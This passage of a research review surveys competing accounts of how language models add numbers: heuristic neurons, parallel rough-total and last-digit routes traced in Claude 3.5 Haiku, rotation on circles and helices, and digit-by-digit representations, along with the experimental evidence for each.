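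In Llama 3 8B, this changed the units digit to the intended value in 81.4% of cases and the tens digit in 68.1%. The rate for the hundreds digit was only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons. The units-digit rate was lower in other models, at 49.4% in Llama 3.2 3B and 42.3% in Llama 3 70B. General damage to the model would have caused random errors, so the high rate in Llama 3 8B is good evidence that particular neurons make particular digits more likely. The same technique corrected 213 of the model's 388 mistakes in the units digit.

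### How the heuristics develop in training

A model might first add in some other way and switch to heuristics later. Nikankin and colleagues looked for this in Pythia-6.9B because its developers had published copies of the model from many points in training. They examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000.

The heuristic neurons of the finished model appeared gradually during training. At each stage, those that lasted to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, which makes it unlikely that the model once relied on a separate mechanism that later disappeared.

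However, even the fully trained Pythia-6.9B solved only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama 3 8B. Its training history may therefore be weak evidence of how a model that adds reliably learned to do so.

### The same neurons in words, code and dates

These experiments all used bare sums. If a model uses the heuristic neurons for addition in general, it should also use them when the same sum appears in a story or a program. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, found the most important neurons for each form, and kept those common to all three.

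The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as the set grew to include less important ones. When the researchers fixed all other neurons in the later layers at their average values, the shared neurons were enough for nearly full performance on addition and subtraction, provided they came from the top 100 to 500 per layer. Fixing only the shared neurons at their average values quickly ruined performance. The attention heads and earlier layers worked normally throughout, so the result concerns only the last stage of the calculation.

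Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none. They concluded that the model uses the same circuit for all three forms and that failures occur when this circuit is in the wrong state.

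The repair rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of these neurons directly make particular answers more likely. Copying their activity from a run that produced 95 may just transfer that answer. The experiment shows that the rest of the model responds to these neurons in the same way whatever the form of the question, but not how the neurons came to make 95 more likely.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that contribute both to plain sums and to answering questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. However, Feucht and colleagues interpret these neurons as parts of a circular representation of numbers, not as separate rules.

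In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues edited the open model OLMo-2 7B. They removed parts of its weights that matter little on average across ordinary text but may matter a lot for a few inputs. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning tests but only 66–74% on arithmetic-heavy tests. In one word problem, it wrote the same working as before, up to 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

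This fits the idea that models add with narrow, specialized parts. It would also fit a model that had memorized many sums, which Merullo and colleagues do not rule out. They also say the model may contain finer structure for arithmetic.

### Are the rules really in the model?

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic themselves, from patterns that people can recognize. They suggest that the 9% of neurons without a label might be heuristics that people cannot recognize. This makes the account hard to refute, since a neuron that fits no rule does not count against it.

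The researchers also had no independent way to tell which neurons followed a rule, so they chose the 60% threshold by estimating false matches and misses by hand. This threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron that responded at random would overlap by about 10% with a rule that covers a tenth of all problems, such as "the first number ends in 8". It would overlap by about 50% with "the first number is even", so 60% is only a little better than chance for that rule. The program also tried 83 remainder rules on each input number and on the result, which gave a neuron with any regular pattern many chances to match something.

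When Du and colleagues applied the method to their 320 neurons, it labelled only 66 of them, about a fifth. They concluded that the problems on which a neuron is most active don't fully show what it does. Their share is lower than the 91% figure partly because they tested only for single digits of the result and left out ranges, remainders and the input numbers.

The labels also change when the same kind of problem is written in symbols, words or code. Among the shared addition neurons that Naganna and colleagues could label in Llama 3 8B, 53.9% had exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, compared with an average of 30.6% across all four operations. Shuffling the labels gave about 5% for addition, so the agreement is more than chance, but a neuron with one fixed rule should have kept the same labels in every format.

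The heuristic neurons may also be parts of a more orderly mechanism. Baeumel and colleagues inspected neurons linked to single digit positions in Llama 3 8B and found many of the same patterns. They suggest that studying a heuristic neuron on its own may give only a rough picture of a larger circuit that computes one digit.

One way to settle this would be to test the heuristics against a rival explanation. Sasaki and colleagues did this for comparisons of quantities by measuring how well several candidate explanations, including the correct rule, predicted a model's behaviour. The knockout tests for arithmetic compare heuristic neurons with other neurons, but they don't compare the full set of heuristics with an explicit algorithm.

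Even if every label were right, many of the rules would describe a neuron's response to the result. A neuron can respond to "the result is between 240 and 270" only if it or something before it has already computed the approximate result. The table's example of this rule comes from layer 31, close to the end of the model. Feucht and colleagues found that the total was already present just after layer 18 in Llama 3.1 8B, where replacing it changed the answer as predicted in nearly all cases. Earlier neurons may therefore do the addition, and some of the late heuristic neurons may convert the total into the right token.

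### How far the findings reach

The experiments used numbers only up to 300, which limits what they can show. No sum exceeds 600, and a few thousand neurons can cover that range with overlapping rules. A rule for results between 150 and 180 would not obviously help add two twelve-digit numbers. A model that can do such sums in one pass would need a vast number of rules or some way to reuse them from one part of the number to the next.

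Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. also identified their neurons using only problems that the model had answered correctly. This excludes only 3% of additions for Llama 3 8B, but most problems for GPT-J, which solved 23% of additions and 9% of subtractions. The problems GPT-J did solve may be unusually easy or familiar. Du et al. avoided this by sampling from all sums up to 999, whether or not the model could solve them, and still found a small set of neurons that addition depended on.

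The models whose neurons these three studies sorted all store multi-digit numbers as single tokens. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect differences in other models. It found that circular number features accounted for 23% of the control over the answer in Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that writes one digit per token, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The two models differ in more than their tokens, and the test did not concern heuristic neurons. But if they represent numbers so differently, Gemma may have no equivalent of the rules found in Llama.

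## The view that models compute a rough total and an exact last digit in parallel

Sorting neurons by type shows which patterns they respond to, but not how one pattern leads to another. Researchers at Anthropic tried to trace those connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the results in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to 36 + 59. In the other paper, Lindsey and colleagues examine where else the model uses the same parts. Together, the papers show how Haiku combines a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit.

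### Building an attribution graph

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons can be hard to read as steps in a calculation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of each of Haiku's MLP layers, using 30 million artificial neurons they call features. The training also encouraged few features to be active at once, and the average was about 235 per token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. The replacement model is Haiku with these features in place of its MLP neurons.

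To explain one answer, the researchers then build an attribution graph:

1. They run Haiku on the prompt, record which features are active, and hold attention fixed as it was in that run.
2. They add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce Haiku's activity, so that the replacement model gives exactly the same output.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
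4. They remove whatever has little influence on the answer, which typically leaves about a tenth of the features, and group similar features by hand.

The graph can show that information about the 59 reached the equals sign, but not why attention moved it there. It also doesn't explain the corrections, which are substantial. Even with 30 million features, the reconstruction error was 21.7%. The graph leaves out features that stayed inactive because something suppressed them. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features' activity in Haiku.

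### Two routes from 36 + 59 to 95

The researchers gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Haiku correctly answers every sum of two numbers below 100 in this format. The graph contained two main routes to the answer, whose features the researchers labelled roughly as follows.

| Stage | Size of the total | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
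| Both numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Total | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The rough-total and last-digit paths both feed into features for totals ending in 95, which raise the score of the right answer. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision, which helps narrow the estimate.

The labels come from operand plots, modelled on those Nikankin and colleagues made for neurons. Each plot shows a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. A feature that responds to one of the numbers makes a stripe. A feature for the total makes a diagonal line, because all the pairs with the same total lie on a diagonal, and a feature for the approximate total makes a broader band. The "6 plus 9" feature makes a regular pattern of isolated dots. The researchers had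 first mislabelled this feature "the total ends in 5", because a 5 tended to come next in the ordinary text where it was active.

### Lookup-table features

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the table's middle row "lookup-table features". Each one connects a pair of inputs to a property of their total, much as a person remembers that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the result passes a threshold. Let p(a) be the contribution of the first number and q(b) that of the second, with the threshold already subtracted, so that the feature is active when p(a) + q(b) is above zero. A feature for "the total is 5" must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3:

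p(1) + q(4) > 0 and p(2) + q(3) > 0

Adding the two lines and regrouping the terms gives

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must then be above zero, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which total 4 and 6. The network therefore can't compute an exact total from two separate numbers in one step. It can do so in two steps with lookup-table features. For example, "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" are separate features that both feed into "ends in 5".

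The argument depends on the kind of neuron a model uses. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B multiplies two weighted sums together, and Feucht and colleagues found that in questions about months or hours, many neurons have one sum that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. The constraint doesn't apply to neurons that multiply, so a model built this way may be able to add without lookup tables.

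### Why two partial answers are enough

If the total ends in 5, it could be 85, 95, 105 and so on, and a rough estimate is enough to identify which. If the estimate is off by at most 4, the true total lies among nine consecutive whole numbers, no two of which share a last digit. For example, an estimate of 92 gives the range from 88 to 96, in which only 95 ends in 5.

A larger error can make the method fail. Suppose it always chooses the number with the right last digit that is closest to the estimate:

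| Estimate of 36 + 59 | Error | Distance to 85 | Distance to 95 | Distance to 105 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 95 |
| 99 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 95 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 85 or 95 |
| 88 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 17 | 85 |

The answer stays correct until the error in the estimate reaches 5, and beyond that it is wrong by 10. A real model has no explicit rule for choosing the closest number. Its features add to the scores of many candidates, so 85 and 95 would get similar scores when the error is close to 5.

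This also explains why the model needs no separate carry. In the column method, the tens digits 3 and 5 alone put the total between 80 and 98. If it ends in 5, it is either 85 or 95, and the carry from 6 + 9 makes it 95. An estimate of 92 also points to 95, because it already includes roughly what the units contribute.

The estimate must therefore contain some information about the units. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105. Long numbers are a problem for this view, as they are for the bag of heuristics. The estimate can still be off by at most 4, so for a twelve-digit total it would have to get almost every digit right. A model would instead have to work on short pieces and pass carries between them.

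Ameisen and colleagues call the process a "graph of heuristics", in contrast to the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues proposed. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, similarly describes the addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B as parallel computations that are each ambiguous but together point to one answer. It still calls that circuit a general and reliable algorithm. A circuit can be both a set of heuristics and a reliable algorithm if its parts always combine to give the right total, which in Haiku's case requires a close enough estimate.

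### Blocking one route at a time

If the routes are separate, blocking one should leave the other working. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the later features on the last-digit route weakened too, but "near 92" stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. When they instead suppressed the features for the rough size of the two numbers, the size route weakened and the last-digit route did not.

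The 98 has the right tens digit, and its last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the researchers warn against reading much into the particular digits. The 98 also doesn't fit easily with the simplest version of the account, because the number ending in 8 that is closest to an estimate of 92 is 88. Either the features for size favour the high 90s more than the label "near 92" implies, or the path of intermediate precision explains the 98.

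With the "6 plus 9" feature suppressed, Haiku's answers varied over a range of about 5, as one would expect if mainly an estimate remained.

Some of this agreement comes from the method. With attention fixed, suppressing a feature is almost certain to weaken the features it connects to directly, because the researchers calculated those connections from the same weights. The changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence, because the way the graph was built doesn't guarantee them.

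### The same features in citations and tables

Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in many passages of ordinary text that did not look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and Haiku was in effect adding 36 and 59 again. The graph for this citation contained five of the features from the plain sum, along with others that represented the journal's founding date.

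The researchers then replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku calculates the year, at least in part, rather than simply retrieving a memorized citation.

The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where one measurement had begun at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Haiku predicted that the measurement would end at minute 45. In a table of business costs, the feature was active where $35,820 followed $26,880 in a column that rose by just under $9,000 a month. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how the model recognizes that such a passage requires addition, or how it finds the numbers to add.

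In all these cases, the model has to write the total next. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the total of 4 + 5 is only an intermediate step, and Haiku correctly writes 27. The graph for this prompt suggests that the features for 4 + 5 both push the model towards writing 9 and supply the 9 to features that multiply it by 3. Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, favour the second use. The model can then use the same lookup table for both final sums and intermediate steps.

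### Evidence from other models

Ameisen and colleagues found similar but less precise features in an 18-layer research model, which answered 98.6% of the same sums correctly. Both models belong to Anthropic, and outsiders cannot inspect them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest replication on an open model in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same 10,000 sums and studied its original neurons rather than a replacement model. For each neuron, they measured how well its contribution to the answer separated totals ending in a given digit from all other totals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best neuron for totals ending in 1 scored 0.999, and they found strong neurons for all ten digits. When they searched for remainders after division by other numbers, they found convincing neurons only for 2 and 5,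 the two that divide 10. If the search were producing patterns by accident, it should have found some for 3 or 7 as well.

The neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may track the approximate total instead. Llama therefore seems to have parts like those at the end of both of Haiku's routes. But the comparison did not cover lookup-table features or test whether one route keeps working when the other is blocked.

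There is stronger evidence that Llama 3.1 8B reuses the same neurons across tasks. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 neurons it uses for both plain sums and calendar questions, accuracy on plain sums fell from 95% to 24%. They also copied the model's internal total from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. Llama often answered 14, as expected, but sometimes answered 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the copied total determined the last two digits but carried no information about the hundreds, because the model never needs to represent hundreds when it works with months.

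The lookup tables are the least certain part of the account. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, an August 2025 review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, warns that replacement models can "shatter" geometric structures. Because training rewards these models for using few features at a time, they may represent one smooth pattern as many separate cases. The review cites the lookup-table features for addition as an example. It adds that a graph shows how a model computes a particular sum, such as 57 + 39, but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

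Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how narrow such features can be. The interpretability company traced how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. One feature affected the answer only when the war began between 1706 and 1714. Earlier work had found neurons in the same model that favoured later years across the whole range of starting years.

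The features may also depend on the training run that produced them. Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 open-source networks of this type, trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the later layers, around half of the active features were close copies of single neurons in the original model. The others varied more between training runs. If the same is true of Haiku, some of its addition features are probably close copies of neurons in the model, but a second replacement model might divide the rest of the calculation differently.

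## The view that models add by rotating numbers on circles

In both accounts so far, the model builds an answer from many partial contributions. Some researchers think these contributions belong to a single calculation, in which the model represents each number as a set of angles and adds the angles. They first found this method in tiny networks trained on a special kind of addition and then looked for it in language models.

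### Addition on a clock face

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 hours is a turn of 90°. Together they make 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. Mathematicians call this modular addition, in which totals start again from zero when they reach a limit called the modulus.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add with a modulus of 113. They showed it 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorized these, but it could solve the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. By then it was representing each number a mainly by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the position of a point on a circle. Here w is the angle between one number and the next. The network then found the position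 of the total:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gave each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as well. The network used five circles, each with a different w, and only the right answer scores highest on all of them.

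When Nanda and colleagues removed the waves belonging to these five circles, the network did no better than chance. Its performance improved slightly when they removed only the other 95% of possible waves. This is unusually strong evidence for an algorithm inside a network, but this network had only one layer and was trained only on modular addition.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the clock and described an alternative, the pizza. In the pizza method, the network also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. If the numbers are at angles α and β, the midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle (α + β)/2, so all pairs with the same total fall on the same line. The network works out which line the midpoint is on, much like finding which slice of pizza a piece of pepperoni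 is on.

The clock algorithm requires multiplying the two positions, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm requires only averages and absolute values, which are easier for ordinary neurons to compute. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with normal attention and another whose attention was held constant. In the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

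The pizza method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the totals differ. The network made up for this by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle need not be opposite on another. It solved 32.8% of problems with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

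Later researchers have questioned whether the two methods are different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained hundreds of small networks and also examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed clock network arranged its pairs of numbers in the same disc as the pizza network. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes a single method for both, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can together identify a number. For example, the only number from 0 to 9 that is odd and divisible by 5 is 5.

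All these networks place numbers on circles, and the dispute is about how they combine the points. The same uncertainty returns in language models.

### Waves in a language model

The last digit of a sum wraps around, so a language model could use a circle to compute it, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. Adding 9 to 6, for example, takes the last digit past 9 and around to 5.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found signs of this in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They measured how much each layer raised or lowered the score of every possible answer, and used Fourier analysis to break this pattern into waves. For 15 + 93, one layer favoured all even numbers. Across the test sums,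 the strongest fast waves repeated about every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers. Slow waves favoured numbers near the right total.

Zhou and colleagues tested what the waves did by filtering them out of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
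| Fast (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

When Zhou and colleagues removed slow waves from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. When they removed fast waves from attention instead, the answers were off by less than 6. The split resembles the two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although they found it in a much older model with a different method.

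These results show that the model needs both kinds of wave, but not how it turns the waves for 15 and 93 into those for 108. The model had also received extra training on exactly this task, but Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which were given only four worked examples in the prompt.

### The helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a fuller account of addition in models without extra training. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5%, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The two older models did far better than in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300.

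In GPT-J, the activations for a number had a part that grew in a nearly straight line with its size and parts that repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A point that moves round a circle while advancing along a line traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined four circles with one line and called the result a generalized helix:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

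The brackets contain nine quantities that depend only on the number. C is a table of weights, fitted separately for each layer, that converts them into the model's activations. To find a number's angle on a circle with period T, divide the number by T, drop any whole turns and multiply by 360°. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
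| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The largest circle, in the last row, already gives the full answer, but the other circles can make larger errors tolerable. Neighbouring numbers on the largest circle are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 2° would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10, they are 36° apart. If that circle supplies the last digit, the largest circle only has to give a rough size, like the estimate in Haiku, and can be wrong by almost 18°. The straight-line part can then separate 95 from 195, which has the same angle as 95 on every circle.

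Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J could add using only a line. They fitted a line to its number representations, and the fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997). But adding positions along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums with totals below 100, while GPT-J solved more than 80% of them.

### Testing the helix by patching

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the activations for the first number. For example, while the model worked on 12 + 59, they might insert the activations for 36 in place of those for 12 and measure how much the score of 95 rose. They then repeated this with approximations of the activations. The table shows the largest average rise at any layer.

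| What they inserted | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The actual activations | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine-part statistical summary (PCA) | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The statistical summary keeps as much of the variation between numbers as nine parts can, but it worked less well than the helix, so the helix seems to capture the information that matters for addition. The helix also worked on numbers that the researchers had left out when fitting it. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data.

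The helix did worse than the statistical summary when GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 or solve x − a = 0. The model probably represents numbers in other ways as well.

### Who does what in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered from 0:

1. After layer 0, the activations for each number form a helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the final position.
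3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 build a helix for the total.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27, with a few attention heads, convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

The model solved 80% of the sums with only 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, working normally and the rest fixed at their average values. The researchers described the input to each of these neurons as a combination of waves and straight lines that depended on the first number, the second number and the total. When they replaced the real inputs with these descriptions, the model kept roughly three-quarters of the performance. Neurons in layers 14–18 depended mainly on the two numbers, and later ones depended more on the total, as the proposed sequence predicts.

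The account also helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The low answers were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to more than 10, as they would be if missed carries caused them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the last step. The strongest wave in the final scores usually has a period of 10, so 85 and 105 also score highly when the answer is 95. The scores also tend to fall as numbers get larger, which favours 85 over 105.

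Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added numbers up to 260, their wrong answers were always off by a multiple of 10. These errors are consistent with rotating numbers on circles, but any method that gets the last digit right and estimates the sum's size poorly would also produce them.

### The missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark understand the central step least. They could not find how the MLPs turn the helices for the two numbers into one for the total. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities from the clock method, but a pizza-like method could also produce a helix for the total. Their case is weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, the only one of the three models that adds reliably. The helix for the total explained less of its behaviour, and they think it may use other methods too.

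Feucht and colleagues object that earlier work on large models, including both of these studies, concentrated on how models represent numbers and did not show how they compute with those representations. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that partly explain the computation. These neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the activations in a fixed direction on its group's circle, and pushes harder the more active it is. For "four hours after 18:00", the pushes within each group the researchers plotted added up to a push toward the angle for 22.

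The group with period 2 has two neurons, one for odd totals and one for even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off both, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. They also changed answers by resetting the angles. For example, changing the internal total from 7 to 6 in "four months after March" should change the answer from July to June, and such changes generally worked. But they had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

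The circles also explain why Llama sometimes answered 114 when Feucht and colleagues copied in a total of 14. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle. The model needs something else to tell them apart, and Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed some neurons with longer periods.

They found that Llama arranges the months on a circle of 12 but doesn't add with it. The circle is absent at the point where the model adds six months to August. A circle in a model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the model calculates by rotating around it.

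### Why different models learn the same circles

Different language models represent numbers in similar ways. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest waves in the number embeddings (the lists of values that represent numbers as they enter a model) were the same in all eight. They also report that making the waves more precise inside a model can reduce its arithmetic errors.

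The similarity between these models may not mean that they all learned the same way to add. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including older word embeddings that no one had trained to do arithmetic. The waves even appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

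Fu and colleagues then tested whether the embeddings separated numbers by their last digit. They trained several networks on the same text and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, scored 85. An LSTM, an older type, had stronger waves with a period of 10 but scored no better than chance. Its embeddings of numbers ending in 5 differed on average from those of numbers ending in 6, but each group was so spread out that the two overlapped. The team includes all four researchers from the 2024 study of GPT-2 XL. That study and others inferred from waves alone that a model had learned remainders, an inference the team now calls unreliable.

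Models can learn from ordinary text to separate the digits. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each training text with numbers from another text, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29, so it had learned much of this structure from the words around each number. When they kept the original numbers but allowed only one per training sequence, the score was 45, which suggests that seeing numbers together also helps.

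They also trained models only on addition. The models learned clear remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 when sums had up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, but not when each sum fitted into a single token. In the longer sums, each token must start again from 000 after 999, whereas a single-token total never wraps around. In base 15, the models learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead. Which circles the models use therefore depends on how people write numbers, even if the method of rotating them does not.

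This learned structure can make addition easier. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on addition from scratch, and it reached only 54% accuracy. When they gave it number embeddings from a model already trained on text, it reached 100%.

### Longer numbers

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that, because Llama's circuit is general, we can expect the model to handle new sums in many forms. The evidence supports this for small numbers in sums, dates and times, but not for numbers of arbitrary length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training improved a model's periodic representations, but its accuracy still collapsed on sums with more digits. The model could have failed to represent the longer numbers or to add them, since longer sums require both.

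Kantamneni and Tegmark analyzed only numbers below 100, partly because GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. They expect models that write one digit per token, such as Gemma 2 9B, to need further steps to combine the digits. A model that splits numbers into groups of three digits faces a similar problem. It could add each group by rotation, but for 400,700 + 200,600 it would also have to carry a 1 from the right-hand group to the left. Angles that wrap around at 1,000 give 300 for the right-hand group and lose that 1.

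## The view that models add digit by digit

Circles with periods of 10 and 100 follow the decimal system, but they do not split a number into digits. For example, the circle with a period of 100 puts 36 and 39 at different angles, although both have the tens digit 3. Some researchers think language models do separate the digits, even when a number is a single token, and then add each column with a different set of neurons. If the models also carried between columns, they would be doing something close to the column method.

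### Numbers stored as separate digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first looked at the mistakes models make. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals up to 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When they varied the number of addends from four to eight, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit, and often not the units digit. For example, given 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. If the model added magnitudes and rounded the result to a whole number, most of its errors should be close to the correct answer.

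Llama 3 8B also had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% when the tens digit did and 92% when the hundreds digit did. Unlike people, the model was no more accurate when the hundreds digit differed than when the units digit did.

Levy and Geva then trained a probe for each digit to map the model's activations to a point on a circle with ten positions. On numbers not used in training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in other bases were usually less than 20% accurate, although base 5 did better. A probe for the whole number, using one circle with 2,000 positions, was right less than 1% of the time.

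That last failure is weak evidence, because neighbouring positions on such a circle are only 0.18° apart. The probes don't rule out the helix either. On a circle with a period of 100, the numbers from 30 to 39 fill one tenth of it, and a probe could learn to label that stretch as a tens digit of 3. A helix with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 might therefore give much the same probe results as separate digits.

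To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change it by 5. For example, moving the tens digit in 375 + 0 should make the model answer 325. The model gave the exact intended answer in 15% of cases for the hundreds, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and about half of its answers were close. A similar edit along a straight line worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles do affect the answer, but the model may well store numbers in other ways too. Since adding 0 changes nothing, the test concerns how the model stores a single number rather than how it adds.

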